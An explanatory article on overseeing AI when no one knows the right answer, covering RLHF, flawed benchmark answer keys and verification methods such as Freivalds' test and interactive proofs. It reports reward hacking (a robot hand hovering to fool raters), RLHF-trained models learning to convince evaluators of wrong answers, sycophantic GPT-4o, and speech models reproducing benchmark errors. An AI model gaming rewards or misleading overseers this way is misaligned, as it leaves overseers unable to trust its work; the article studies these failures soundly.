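# Overseeing AI when no human knows the right answer

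## What it means to oversee an AI model

Overseeing an AI model means deciding which of its outputs to reward, trust or use. The overseer may be a contractor who rates answers, a team that decides whether to release a new model, a programmer reviewing a suggested code change, or another computer program. Most of the methods now in use were developed at a time when someone already knew what a good answer looked like.

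A language model begins as a predictor of text. Its developers feed it an enormous amount of writing and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and does little else. Developers then train it further, in stages called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives an example of the difference. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 produced George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, a model that had been through post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Much of the human judgement involved in training a model comes in during post-training.

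### Where people judge a model

People judge an AI model's work when developers train it, when they test it, and when someone has to decide whether to act on its output.

In training, people supply labels (recorded judgements, or example answers for the model to imitate) and preference ratings (which of several outputs a person liked best). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, and its datasets held example answers for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of outputs for 33,000. Developers still buy this kind of work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5, the company uses outside workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

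Developers now use ratings alongside a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As Lambert explains, the model earns a reward when its answer matches a known correct one or passes an automatic test. A person still has to supply the correct answer or write the test. The method also needs problems of the right difficulty. If the model always or never solves a problem, all its attempts earn the same reward and it learns nothing, so many developers keep only the problems it solves 20 to 80% of the time. To find those problems, they have to know which attempts were right.

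Developers mostly evaluate models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Ouyang and colleagues combined public benchmarks with new ratings from their contractors. The Sonnet 5 card covers the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, software engineering, legal work, health care, bioinformatics and many other areas. In each case, someone chose the tasks and decided what would count as success.

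The last point at which people oversee a model is when they use it. A programmer merges the model's code or sends it back, and a doctor acts on a suggested diagnosis or ignores it. These decisions are scattered and often quick, and most leave no record. But some are used in training, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a chatbot's replies.

### What an overseer compares an answer with

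Four terms are easiest to learn from the example of a village fair that gives a prize for the best guess at how many sweets are in a jar.

In a contest to guess the number of sweets in a jar, the ground truth is the actual number, whether or not anyone has counted. The answer key is the number the organiser wrote down and sealed in an envelope. The two usually agree, but if the organiser miscounted, a contestant who guesses the true number will lose to one who happens to repeat the mistake. Counting the sweets is an external check, because it tests a guess without relying on anyone who already knew the answer. Reward hacking is secretly opening the envelope and copying the number. The contestant then scores perfectly on the measure, closeness to the number in the envelope, without showing any of the skill the contest was meant to test.

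For an AI model, the answer key is the file of recorded human answers behind a benchmark or a training set, and it may contain errors. An external check might be a test run, a laboratory experiment or a program that checks proofs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates reward hacking with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it shuts its eyes. In another of the paper's examples, the designers notice that a robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so they reward it for using bleach, and it pours the bleach down the drain. Reward hacking doesn't require any intent to cheat, because training strengthens whatever scores well, including tricks.

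### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents on such goals by showing a person two video clips, each a second or two long, and asking which was better. One goal was a backflip by a simulated robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, reports that the robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, but this produced a less elegant backflip.

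The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For language models it has four steps, and the InstructGPT version is the usual reference.

The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and a person compares them. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine outputs at a time. This is efficient because a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

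In the third step the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. It reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. The difference between two such numbers gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either one. If A scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is about 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. The developers adjust the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

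The fourth step is optimisation. The language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them with no person present, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For InstructGPT this step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. In simplified form, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the output, π the probability that the model in training gives to that output, and π₀ the probability that it gave before this step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting towards outputs that the earlier model would rarely have written, and β sets its strength. Ouyang and colleagues included it because a model that chases the reward model's score too hard starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

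Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. But the InstructGPT team wrote that the training procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves. Those contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

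### How a rater's mistake becomes part of the target

None of the four steps uses the ground truth. The reward model learns what raters choose, including their mistakes. Even careful raters often have no correct option to choose. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in such data need only be better than the alternatives shown, and that all the answers may be wrong.

Raters' careless mistakes do limited harm. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so even when one clip is far better than the other, the rater will pick it only 95% of the time. Over thousands of comparisons, these mistakes go in both directions and roughly cancel.

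Adding more raters doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Suppose that raters with no medical training compare two answers about a drug dose, one confident and wrong, the other hesitant and right, and that 70% of them choose the confident one. By the formula above, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores the wrong answer about 0.85 higher (the natural logarithm of 70/30). Hiring ten times as many raters of the same kind only makes the estimate of 0.85 more precise. The optimisation step then trains the AI model to give confident wrong answers more often, because they receive higher rewards.

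The effect showed up in the first experiments. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover in the camera's line of sight, where it appeared to hold the object without touching it, and the raters approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth, which was possible because the researchers could see that the hand was empty. With text, the habits that raters accidentally reward include flattery, length and certain formats. Lambert describes length and formatting as fairly easy to detect and reduce. Flattery is harder to reduce because it reflects a preference of the raters that their instructions probably don't mention.

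In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct, on questions about long reading passages and on programming problems. After RLHF, the models were no better at either task, but they were better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct. The false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programming problems. The time limit presumably contributed a lot to this effect, and evaluators with several hours would have caught more errors. The researchers could measure the effect only because they had the correct answers.

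In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The tests before release looked good, but none of them tracked flattery. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured users' approval, which flattery tends to win.

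### The phrase "scalable oversight"

The wider problem is called "scalable oversight", a term whose meaning has shifted. When Amodei and colleagues wrote about it in 2016, the problem was the overseer's limited time. The owner of the office knows what a clean office is and could judge the robot's work properly by spending a few hours on it, but can't do so for every training example. The robot therefore has to learn from signals that are easy to collect, such as visible dirt, and an occasional thorough inspection. The 2017 work on video clips addressed the same problem, and reported that people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. By 2022 the problem was the overseer's limited knowledge, and this is the usual sense today. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising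 systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Its example, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is a group of people with no medical training who try to get reliably good medical advice from a model without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. Clinicians only score the attempt at the end. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also uses the term in this later sense, for evaluation that keeps working once models reach roughly human level. Many of the proposed methods use AI systems to assist the overseer, for instance by having two of them debate.

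### A school problem and an open conjecture

Suppose a model has to solve 3x + 7 = 22 and answers that x = 5. A mathematics teacher overseeing the model can easily check this. She can look up the answer in the textbook, solve the equation herself, or substitute 5 for x and see that 15 + 7 = 22. The substitution is an external check and would work even if the textbook had a misprint. A developer can automate the substitution or the comparison with the textbook's answer, and use it as a training reward or a benchmark score millions of times at almost no cost.

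Now the same model proposes a sixty-page proof of a conjecture that has been open for forty years. There is a ground truth here too, since the conjecture is either true or false and the proof either holds or has a gap, but nobody knows the answer yet. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about judging hard tasks when the truth exists but is out of reach, Leike (2024) says researchers have usually measured progress by running something to see what happens, as with code, or by paying someone more expert for a better label. Leike expects both methods to stop working eventually. Perhaps a dozen people in the world could follow the proof, and none of them knew beforehand whether the conjecture was true. Paying ordinary raters to say which of two proofs looks better would be worse than useless, because it would train the model to write proofs that look good, whether or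 not they hold.

The teacher, or the specialist who takes over from her, can't look up the answer, but she can read all sixty pages, which may take months. She can also ask for a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Or she can have other models look for a gap in the proof, or refuse to accept the result for now.

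## When no one holds the right answer

Somebody already knows the answer to the school equation or can work it out in a minute, but nobody knows whether the open conjecture is true, no matter how much the overseer is willing to spend. Many real tasks fall somewhere between the two. People often group several different situations together when they say that humans can no longer check AI's work.

### Four situations

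Take a single claim by a model, an overseer who has to accept or reject it, and a date by which the overseer must decide. One of four things is then true:

1. An expert already knows. The rater doesn't have the answer, but somebody else does, and the overseer can ask or look it up.
2. Experts could work it out. Nobody has the answer yet, but people with the right training could reach it before the date, at a price.
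3. Only an external check can settle it. No person has the answer or could work it out in time, but a proof checker, a test run or an experiment can still show whether the claim is right.
4. Nothing settles it in time. No person has the answer, and no check will give a verdict before the overseer has to decide.

The overseer can buy an answer key only if an expert knows the answer or could work it out. A claim passes the transition when no one knows the answer or could work it out before the decision is due.

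We can expect more and more claims to be beyond people's ability to check. Leike points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI progress lets models tackle harder tasks but doesn't raise the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate.

### From a drug query to a safety method

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. A rater with no medical training may not know that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, but any pharmacist does, so the developer needs to hire pharmacists. Now suppose the user has three rare conditions and asks which of two treatments will work better. If no trial has enrolled such patients, no doctor knows the answer either. A trial might settle the question in five years, but the patient needs treatment this week.

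If a model rewrites 30,000 lines of a payment system, nobody knows whether the new version is correct, but a team of programmers could read it over a few weeks and form a decent opinion. Their opinion could still be wrong because, as Leike says of a similar example, people are not very good at finding bugs. If the company wants to release the change tomorrow, the programmers won't have time to read it, and the company can rely only on automatic tests.

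The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, has been in three of the four situations. Before November 2026, nobody knew whether it was true, so a model that simply answered "true" was making a claim that nothing could settle in useful time. If a model had supplied a proof in Lean, a computer could have checked it. Mathematicians using AI proved the hypothesis that November. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Lean version of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement that implies the original. A rater can now look up the answer, so claims can also move from having no known answer to having one.

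Suppose a company says that a training method that keeps its current models honest will still work on models two generations ahead. Experiments on current models are relevant evidence, but they can't settle the matter because the future models don't exist yet. By the time they do, the company will have used the method to train them. Leike gives economic policy as an example from outside AI. When asked whether anyone has a good system for working out which policies are good, Leike didn't know.

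### One answer, many claims

A single answer can contain claims in all four situations, so a model need not become too capable to oversee all at once. A model's report on a new battery material might give the melting point of lithium, which is in reference books, and a derivation that a physicist could check in a week. It might also predict a conductivity that only a laboratory measurement can confirm, and forecast that the material will dominate the market in 2045. An overseer can accept the melting point today without judging the forecast.

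Models that produce new mathematics still make mistakes that a child would notice. Kelly and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98% of the questions right on a single try. On a stricter score that required consistent success across a family of four closely related questions, they averaged only 85.8%. Across all 18 models, nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved reading an image, which is work that anybody can oversee.

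*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark with no answer key. It consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Epoch AI, the research group that published the benchmark, says the method works only if someone has first translated the conjecture into Lean correctly.

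### Hallucination, superhuman skill and disputed values

Hallucination, in which a model confidently makes something up, is a separate problem. If a chatbot invents a court case, anyone with access to a legal database can show that the case doesn't exist. Researchers usually study hallucination where the answers are known. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, an account by the testing firm Artificial Analysis of its methods, describes a 3,000-question hallucination test that the firm can score only because it has the answers.

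The transition also doesn't depend on whether a model is better than people in general. Chess programs beat every human player, yet overseeing them is easy because, as Leike notes, you can look at who won. A very weak model, though, can produce a claim about the year 2060 that nobody can check.

Disagreement about values can survive full knowledge of the facts. Two people may know all the facts about a proposed law on assisted dying and still disagree about whether to pass it, and a better-informed overseer wouldn't help. Some tasks also have more than one right answer. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested 11 speech recognition systems on people who stutter. A valid transcript can keep every repetition or give the sentence the speaker meant to say, and the ranking of the systems depended on which kind the researchers used. More knowledge wouldn't settle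 which to use, because the choice depends on what the transcript is for.

### A model that is better than its answer key

The transition is easy to miss, because an overseer with an answer key goes on getting scores whether or not the key is right.

Imagine a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose key is 90% correct. Model A is 95% correct, and its errors are independent of the key's, which means that it is no more likely to slip on a question where the key is wrong than on any other. The questions then divide like this:

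| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 855 | 95 |
| Model A wrong | 45 | 5 |

Model A agrees with the key on the 855 questions where both are right. It also agrees on the 5 where both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. That makes 860 out of 1,000, or

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

Model B has copied the key, errors included. It agrees with the key on all 1,000 questions and is right on 900 of them. Model B therefore scores 100% on the test and Model A scores 86%, even though Model A is five points more accurate. A model that got every question right would score 90%, and a model can score higher than that only by repeating some of the key's mistakes.

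If developers train on this key, Model A gets no marks for 95 right answers and full marks for 5 wrong ones, so training rewards it for becoming more like Model B. Random errors in a key, such as careless ratings, do limited harm because a model can reproduce them only by memorising them. A misconception shared by the people who wrote the key does more harm because a model can learn it and apply it to new questions.

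As models improve, a larger share of the answers that the key marks wrong are actually right, so a key that was good enough to compare weak models can be nearly useless for finding a strong model's mistakes. If a model is only 60% correct, again with independent errors, the same key marks 420 of its answers wrong, and 60 of those (14%) are right. For Model A, the key marks 140 answers wrong, and 95 of those (68%) are right.

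### Errors in benchmark answers

Real answer keys for hard questions contain many errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions by experts in many subjects, organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. A large team at the Chinese company Alibaba later checked all of them. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 668 questions passed as they stood, 1,143 needed repair, and 689 remained uncertain. Some of the repairs were only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the low number that passed makes the problem look worse than it is. One clear error in the key concerned a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. If the same model does both, it should accept every word, but the key's author gave a rate below 100%,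 reasoning that different computer hardware routines produce slightly different numbers.

On the repaired benchmark, the models' scores rose by seven to ten points on average. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. That jump probably overstates how much the old key had lowered scores. The reviewers had several models attempt each question eight times and treated strong disagreement with the key as one sign of a faulty question, which made it easier to catch errors in the key that the models disagreed with than errors they shared.

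Each of the 689 uncertain questions has an official answer, but a team of specialists with ample time couldn't establish whether the question and answer were sound. The reasons included unstated assumptions, disagreement among experts and gaps in the team's knowledge. Among the questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged 36.8% of the mathematics answers definitely wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers and left most of the others undecided. Some of the uncertainty was by choice, because the team set aside subjects in which correctness is hard to establish.

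A smaller audit of physics questions from the same benchmark had similar results. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had an official answer that was wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it was marked wrong.

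Careful vetting by specialists doesn't prevent this. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by mathematicians, most of which would take a researcher hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI then corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

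Looking for disagreement between models and the answer key is also a low-effort way to find errors in easier tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, had people recheck every multiple-choice question on which no more than one model matched the key. This exposed two errors among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. The method can't find mistakes that the models and the key share, like the 5 in the table above, and it would find nothing with Model B.

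The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted it in October 2026 and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68% overall and 78% on the reasoning half. The grader is still a language model that compares each answer with the key. *ODSA* (2026) used the same kind of grader on questions from the 668 that passed the Alibaba audit, and calls this a simple task because the grader never has to solve the problem. But even a grader that compares perfectly will mark correct answers wrong wherever the key still has errors.

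### Speech recognition

Speech recognition reached this point earlier than most fields. The standard measure is the word error rate, the share of words on which a system differs from a human transcript. Human transcribers make mistakes too, and *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) puts their error rate as low as 5.8%. In 2017 researchers first claimed that a system had matched professional transcribers on ordinary conversation, but they scored both against a transcript by other human transcribers. The speakers did say particular words, so a right answer exists, but the only way to find it is to ask more listeners, who lack the context the speakers shared.

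Speech recognition systems' measured error rates fell when the reference transcripts were corrected. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) corrected a test's transcripts and also changed its scoring rules. The lowest error rate for a research system fell to 2.3%. *AA-WER v2.0* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes similar corrections to two other tests, one of speeches in the European Parliament and one of company earnings calls. In the parliamentary transcripts, "third countries" had become "third counties". The corrections lowered measured error by an average of 3.5 percentage points for the speeches and 5.6 for the calls. Artificial Analysis dropped another test, of recorded meetings, because correcting it would have taken too many judgement calls.

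Only Google's Chirp 2 did worse on the corrected speeches, by 1.4 points. A system that had learned some of the old errors would be expected to do worse, though there could be other causes.

There is stronger evidence that speech systems do this. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) studied 11 openly available systems on the same parliamentary recordings. They looked for places where a panel of other systems unanimously contradicted the official transcript, and found at least one in 40% of the clips. On a subset that people had corrected by hand, the human corrections included 93% of the flagged errors. The official transcripts often leave out courtesies, such as the "Thank you" before "Mr President".

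The highest-scoring systems tended to reproduce such errors. When the researchers silenced a number in a recording, these systems sometimes still wrote the number from the official transcript. Yet they could still often transcribe a disputed phrase correctly when they were given only a short stretch of audio around it. They had learned to recognise this benchmark's recordings and to write what its transcripts were likely to contain, as Model B does.

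### Raters misled by trained models

A flawed answer key at least stays the same during training, but human raters are harder to protect. In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, training models on human approval made them more convincing but no more accurate.

The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students with Python experience to judge its solutions to programming problems. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar answers and the other from the preferences of users of a public chatbot site. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they imitated a hurried rater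 by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers (reading) | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences (reading) | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests (programming) | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain them. Laziness among the raters doesn't explain them either, since in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence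 and contradicted itself less.

For comparison, the researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, was the main cause. The correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people with no time limit, so experts could work out the answers, but the raters didn't have enough time.

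The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact percentages. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 was a related failure, though the problem there was more approval of bad behaviour than acceptance of false answers.

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't guarantee that people can follow its solutions, either. In a 2024 talk, Leike described an OpenAI experiment in which people had 45 seconds to judge solutions to grade-school math problems. As the model was trained only for correct answers, the judges became worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones.

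## Why checking an answer can be easier than finding it

An overseer with no answer key can still test a claim if testing it takes less work than producing it did. Most proposals for overseeing very capable models rely on this. For example, one way to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8051 is to try dividing it by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). The 23rd attempt succeeds, giving 83 × 97, and checking that answer takes one multiplication. Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), can skip the search, so the difficulty of finding an answer depends on who is looking, even though the check stays the same.

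With bigger numbers the difference becomes enormous. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered prizes for factoring them. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored one that has 270 digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number, its two 135-digit factors and little else. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics chip). Anthropic's model Claude helped by adapting existing factoring software to run on such chips. Multiplying the factors by the school method takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, so a patient person could check the result on paper in a few days.

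Checking an answer also doesn't require trusting the person who found it. Earlier that month Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that Lu claimed to have used pencil and paper, and that AI seemingly played no part, though Cognition's AI agent gave conflicting accounts. Anyone could check the number by doing the division, without knowing how it was found.

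### Certificates and the class NP

A certificate is extra information supplied with an answer that lets a checker confirm it with little work. For the answer "yes, 8051 has smaller factors", the factor 83 is a certificate, because a checker can confirm the answer by dividing 8051 by 83.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of asking whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But given a list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850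 pairs to check that they are all friends.

P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. If P and NP were the same class, every question whose "yes" is quick to check with a certificate would also be quick to answer without one. Most researchers think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

### Freivalds' test

A checker can sometimes use random numbers instead of a certificate. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised the standard example in the 1970s.

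Suppose a model multiplies two tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and claims that the product is C. The entry in row i and column j of the true product comes from multiplying row i of A by column j of B, number by number, and adding up the results. That takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ in all. Freivalds' test is cheaper:

1. Choose a column x of n random numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal chance.
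2. Work out Bx, and then A(Bx).
3. Work out Cx.
4. If the two results differ anywhere, reject C.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, and the test does this three times, so one trial takes about 3n². If C is right, the results always agree.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the model writes 51 instead of 50. With x = (0, 1), A(Bx) is (22, 50) and Cx is (22, 51), so the test rejects C. It also rejects C with x = (1, 1). But it misses the error with (0, 0) and (1, 0), because they multiply the wrong column by zero. Each trial therefore has a probability of exactly one half of catching this mistake.

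A trial is at least as likely to catch an error in larger matrices. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some column j. In that entry's row, the difference between A(Bx) and Cx is d times the jth number in x, plus an amount that depends only on the other numbers in x. Changing the jth number from 0 to 1 changes this difference by d, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. The chance that a trial misses the error is therefore at most 1/2.

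For n = 1000, the school method takes 10⁹ multiplications and one trial takes about 3 × 10⁶. Twenty trials with fresh random numbers take 6 × 10⁷, about a seventeenth of the work, and the chance that a wrong C passes all of them is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Ordinary spot checks are far less effective. With the 3 million multiplications needed for one trial, an overseer could recompute 3,000 of the million entries and would have a 0.3% chance of finding a single wrong one. The random column works better because it combines all the entries in a row, so one wrong entry changes the result for half of all possible columns.

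There are faster ways to multiply matrices, so the comparison with n³ overstates the test's advantage. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the work in the best possible method grows roughly as n^(9/4), as described in Aaronson (2026), *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. The work in Freivalds' test grows as n². Matrix multiplication is therefore one of the few tasks for which we have a proof that checking an answer takes less work than finding it. The proven advantage is modest. For n = 1000 it is a factor of a little under six, ignoring constant factors.

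### Interactive proofs

A checker can do much more if it can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a powerful "prover" makes a claim, and a much weaker "verifier" questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives two requirements: an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a correct claim, and any cheating prover must have only a small probability of convincing it of an incorrect one.

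A technique called sum-check makes this possible for some very long calculations. Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of a formula's values over all combinations of its variables, each of which can be 0 or 1. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many for the verifier to add up. As an example with two variables, let the formula be g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1. Its four values are 1, 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 9, but the prover claims 10.

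1. The verifier asks for the total over y only, as a formula in x. The true formula is 5x + 2, which gives 2 and 7 for x = 0 and x = 1. These add up to 9 and would expose the false claim, so the prover sends 6x + 2 instead, which gives 2 and 8.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4. According to the prover's formula, g(4, y) should add up to 26 over y = 0 and y = 1. The true total is 22, so the prover now has another false claim to defend.
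3. The verifier asks for g(4, y) as a formula in y. The true one is 4y + 9. To reach 26, the prover sends 8y + 9.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3, and works out g(4, 3) directly. The result is 21, but the prover's formula gives 33, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The formulas 6x + 2 and 5x + 2 agree only at x = 0, so the prover's first lie would have gone undetected only if the verifier had happened to pick 0. That is very unlikely when the verifier picks from a huge range of numbers. With 100 variables, the conversation has 100 rounds, and the verifier evaluates the formula once instead of 2¹⁰⁰ times.

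In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that two classes of yes-or-no questions, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the questions that a fast verifier can settle by questioning a prover. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. One PSPACE question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A weak verifier can't play through all the possible games on a large board, but it can determine who wins by questioning a powerful, untrusted prover.

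The theorem requires the computation to be written out in full, a condition that matters a great deal for AI. Guan and colleagues point out that the theorem no longer holds in general when part of the computation is a black box that the verifier can consult but not look inside, such as a person's judgement or a database. The example above suggests why. The verifier evaluated g at x = 4 and y = 3, although both variables were supposed to be 0 or 1. This was possible because g is a formula, which still has a value at those inputs. A human judge has no way to say what the verdict would be if the answer to a yes-or-no question were 4.

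Guan and colleagues describe a way to check a computation without repeating every human judgement in it, provided the result stays the same when a small fraction of those judgements change. A false result then requires many false judgements, so the verifier can catch one by sampling. Because the AI model is software, the verifier can also restore it to a saved state before asking a different question, which keeps the model from adapting its answers to earlier questions. In a small experiment with an image classifier in place of the human judge, the verifier typically consulted the classifier about 76 times, compared with up to 67 million times for the full computation. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. It also doesn't cover tasks in which one judgement can determine the result, such as checking whether a long contract contains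 a ruinous clause.

### Premise: checking is easier than finding

The hope that people can oversee models more capable than themselves depends on four conditions. Checking an answer must be easier than finding it, this must be true for the tasks that matter, someone must be able to state the task precisely, and the check must stay reliable even when answers are optimized to pass it. Factoring a number meets all four conditions, but most work that people want from AI meets only some.

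Nobody has proved in general that finding an answer is harder than checking it, so P and NP might be the same. Fortnow is confident that they differ but doesn't expect to live to see a proof, by human or machine. Aaronson, writing a week earlier, felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Aaronson was optimistic partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called this the year's most important result in the field so far.

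Another recent result narrowed the gap. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a long list of simple conditions. Many researchers had assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that any method must take time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. But the result has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

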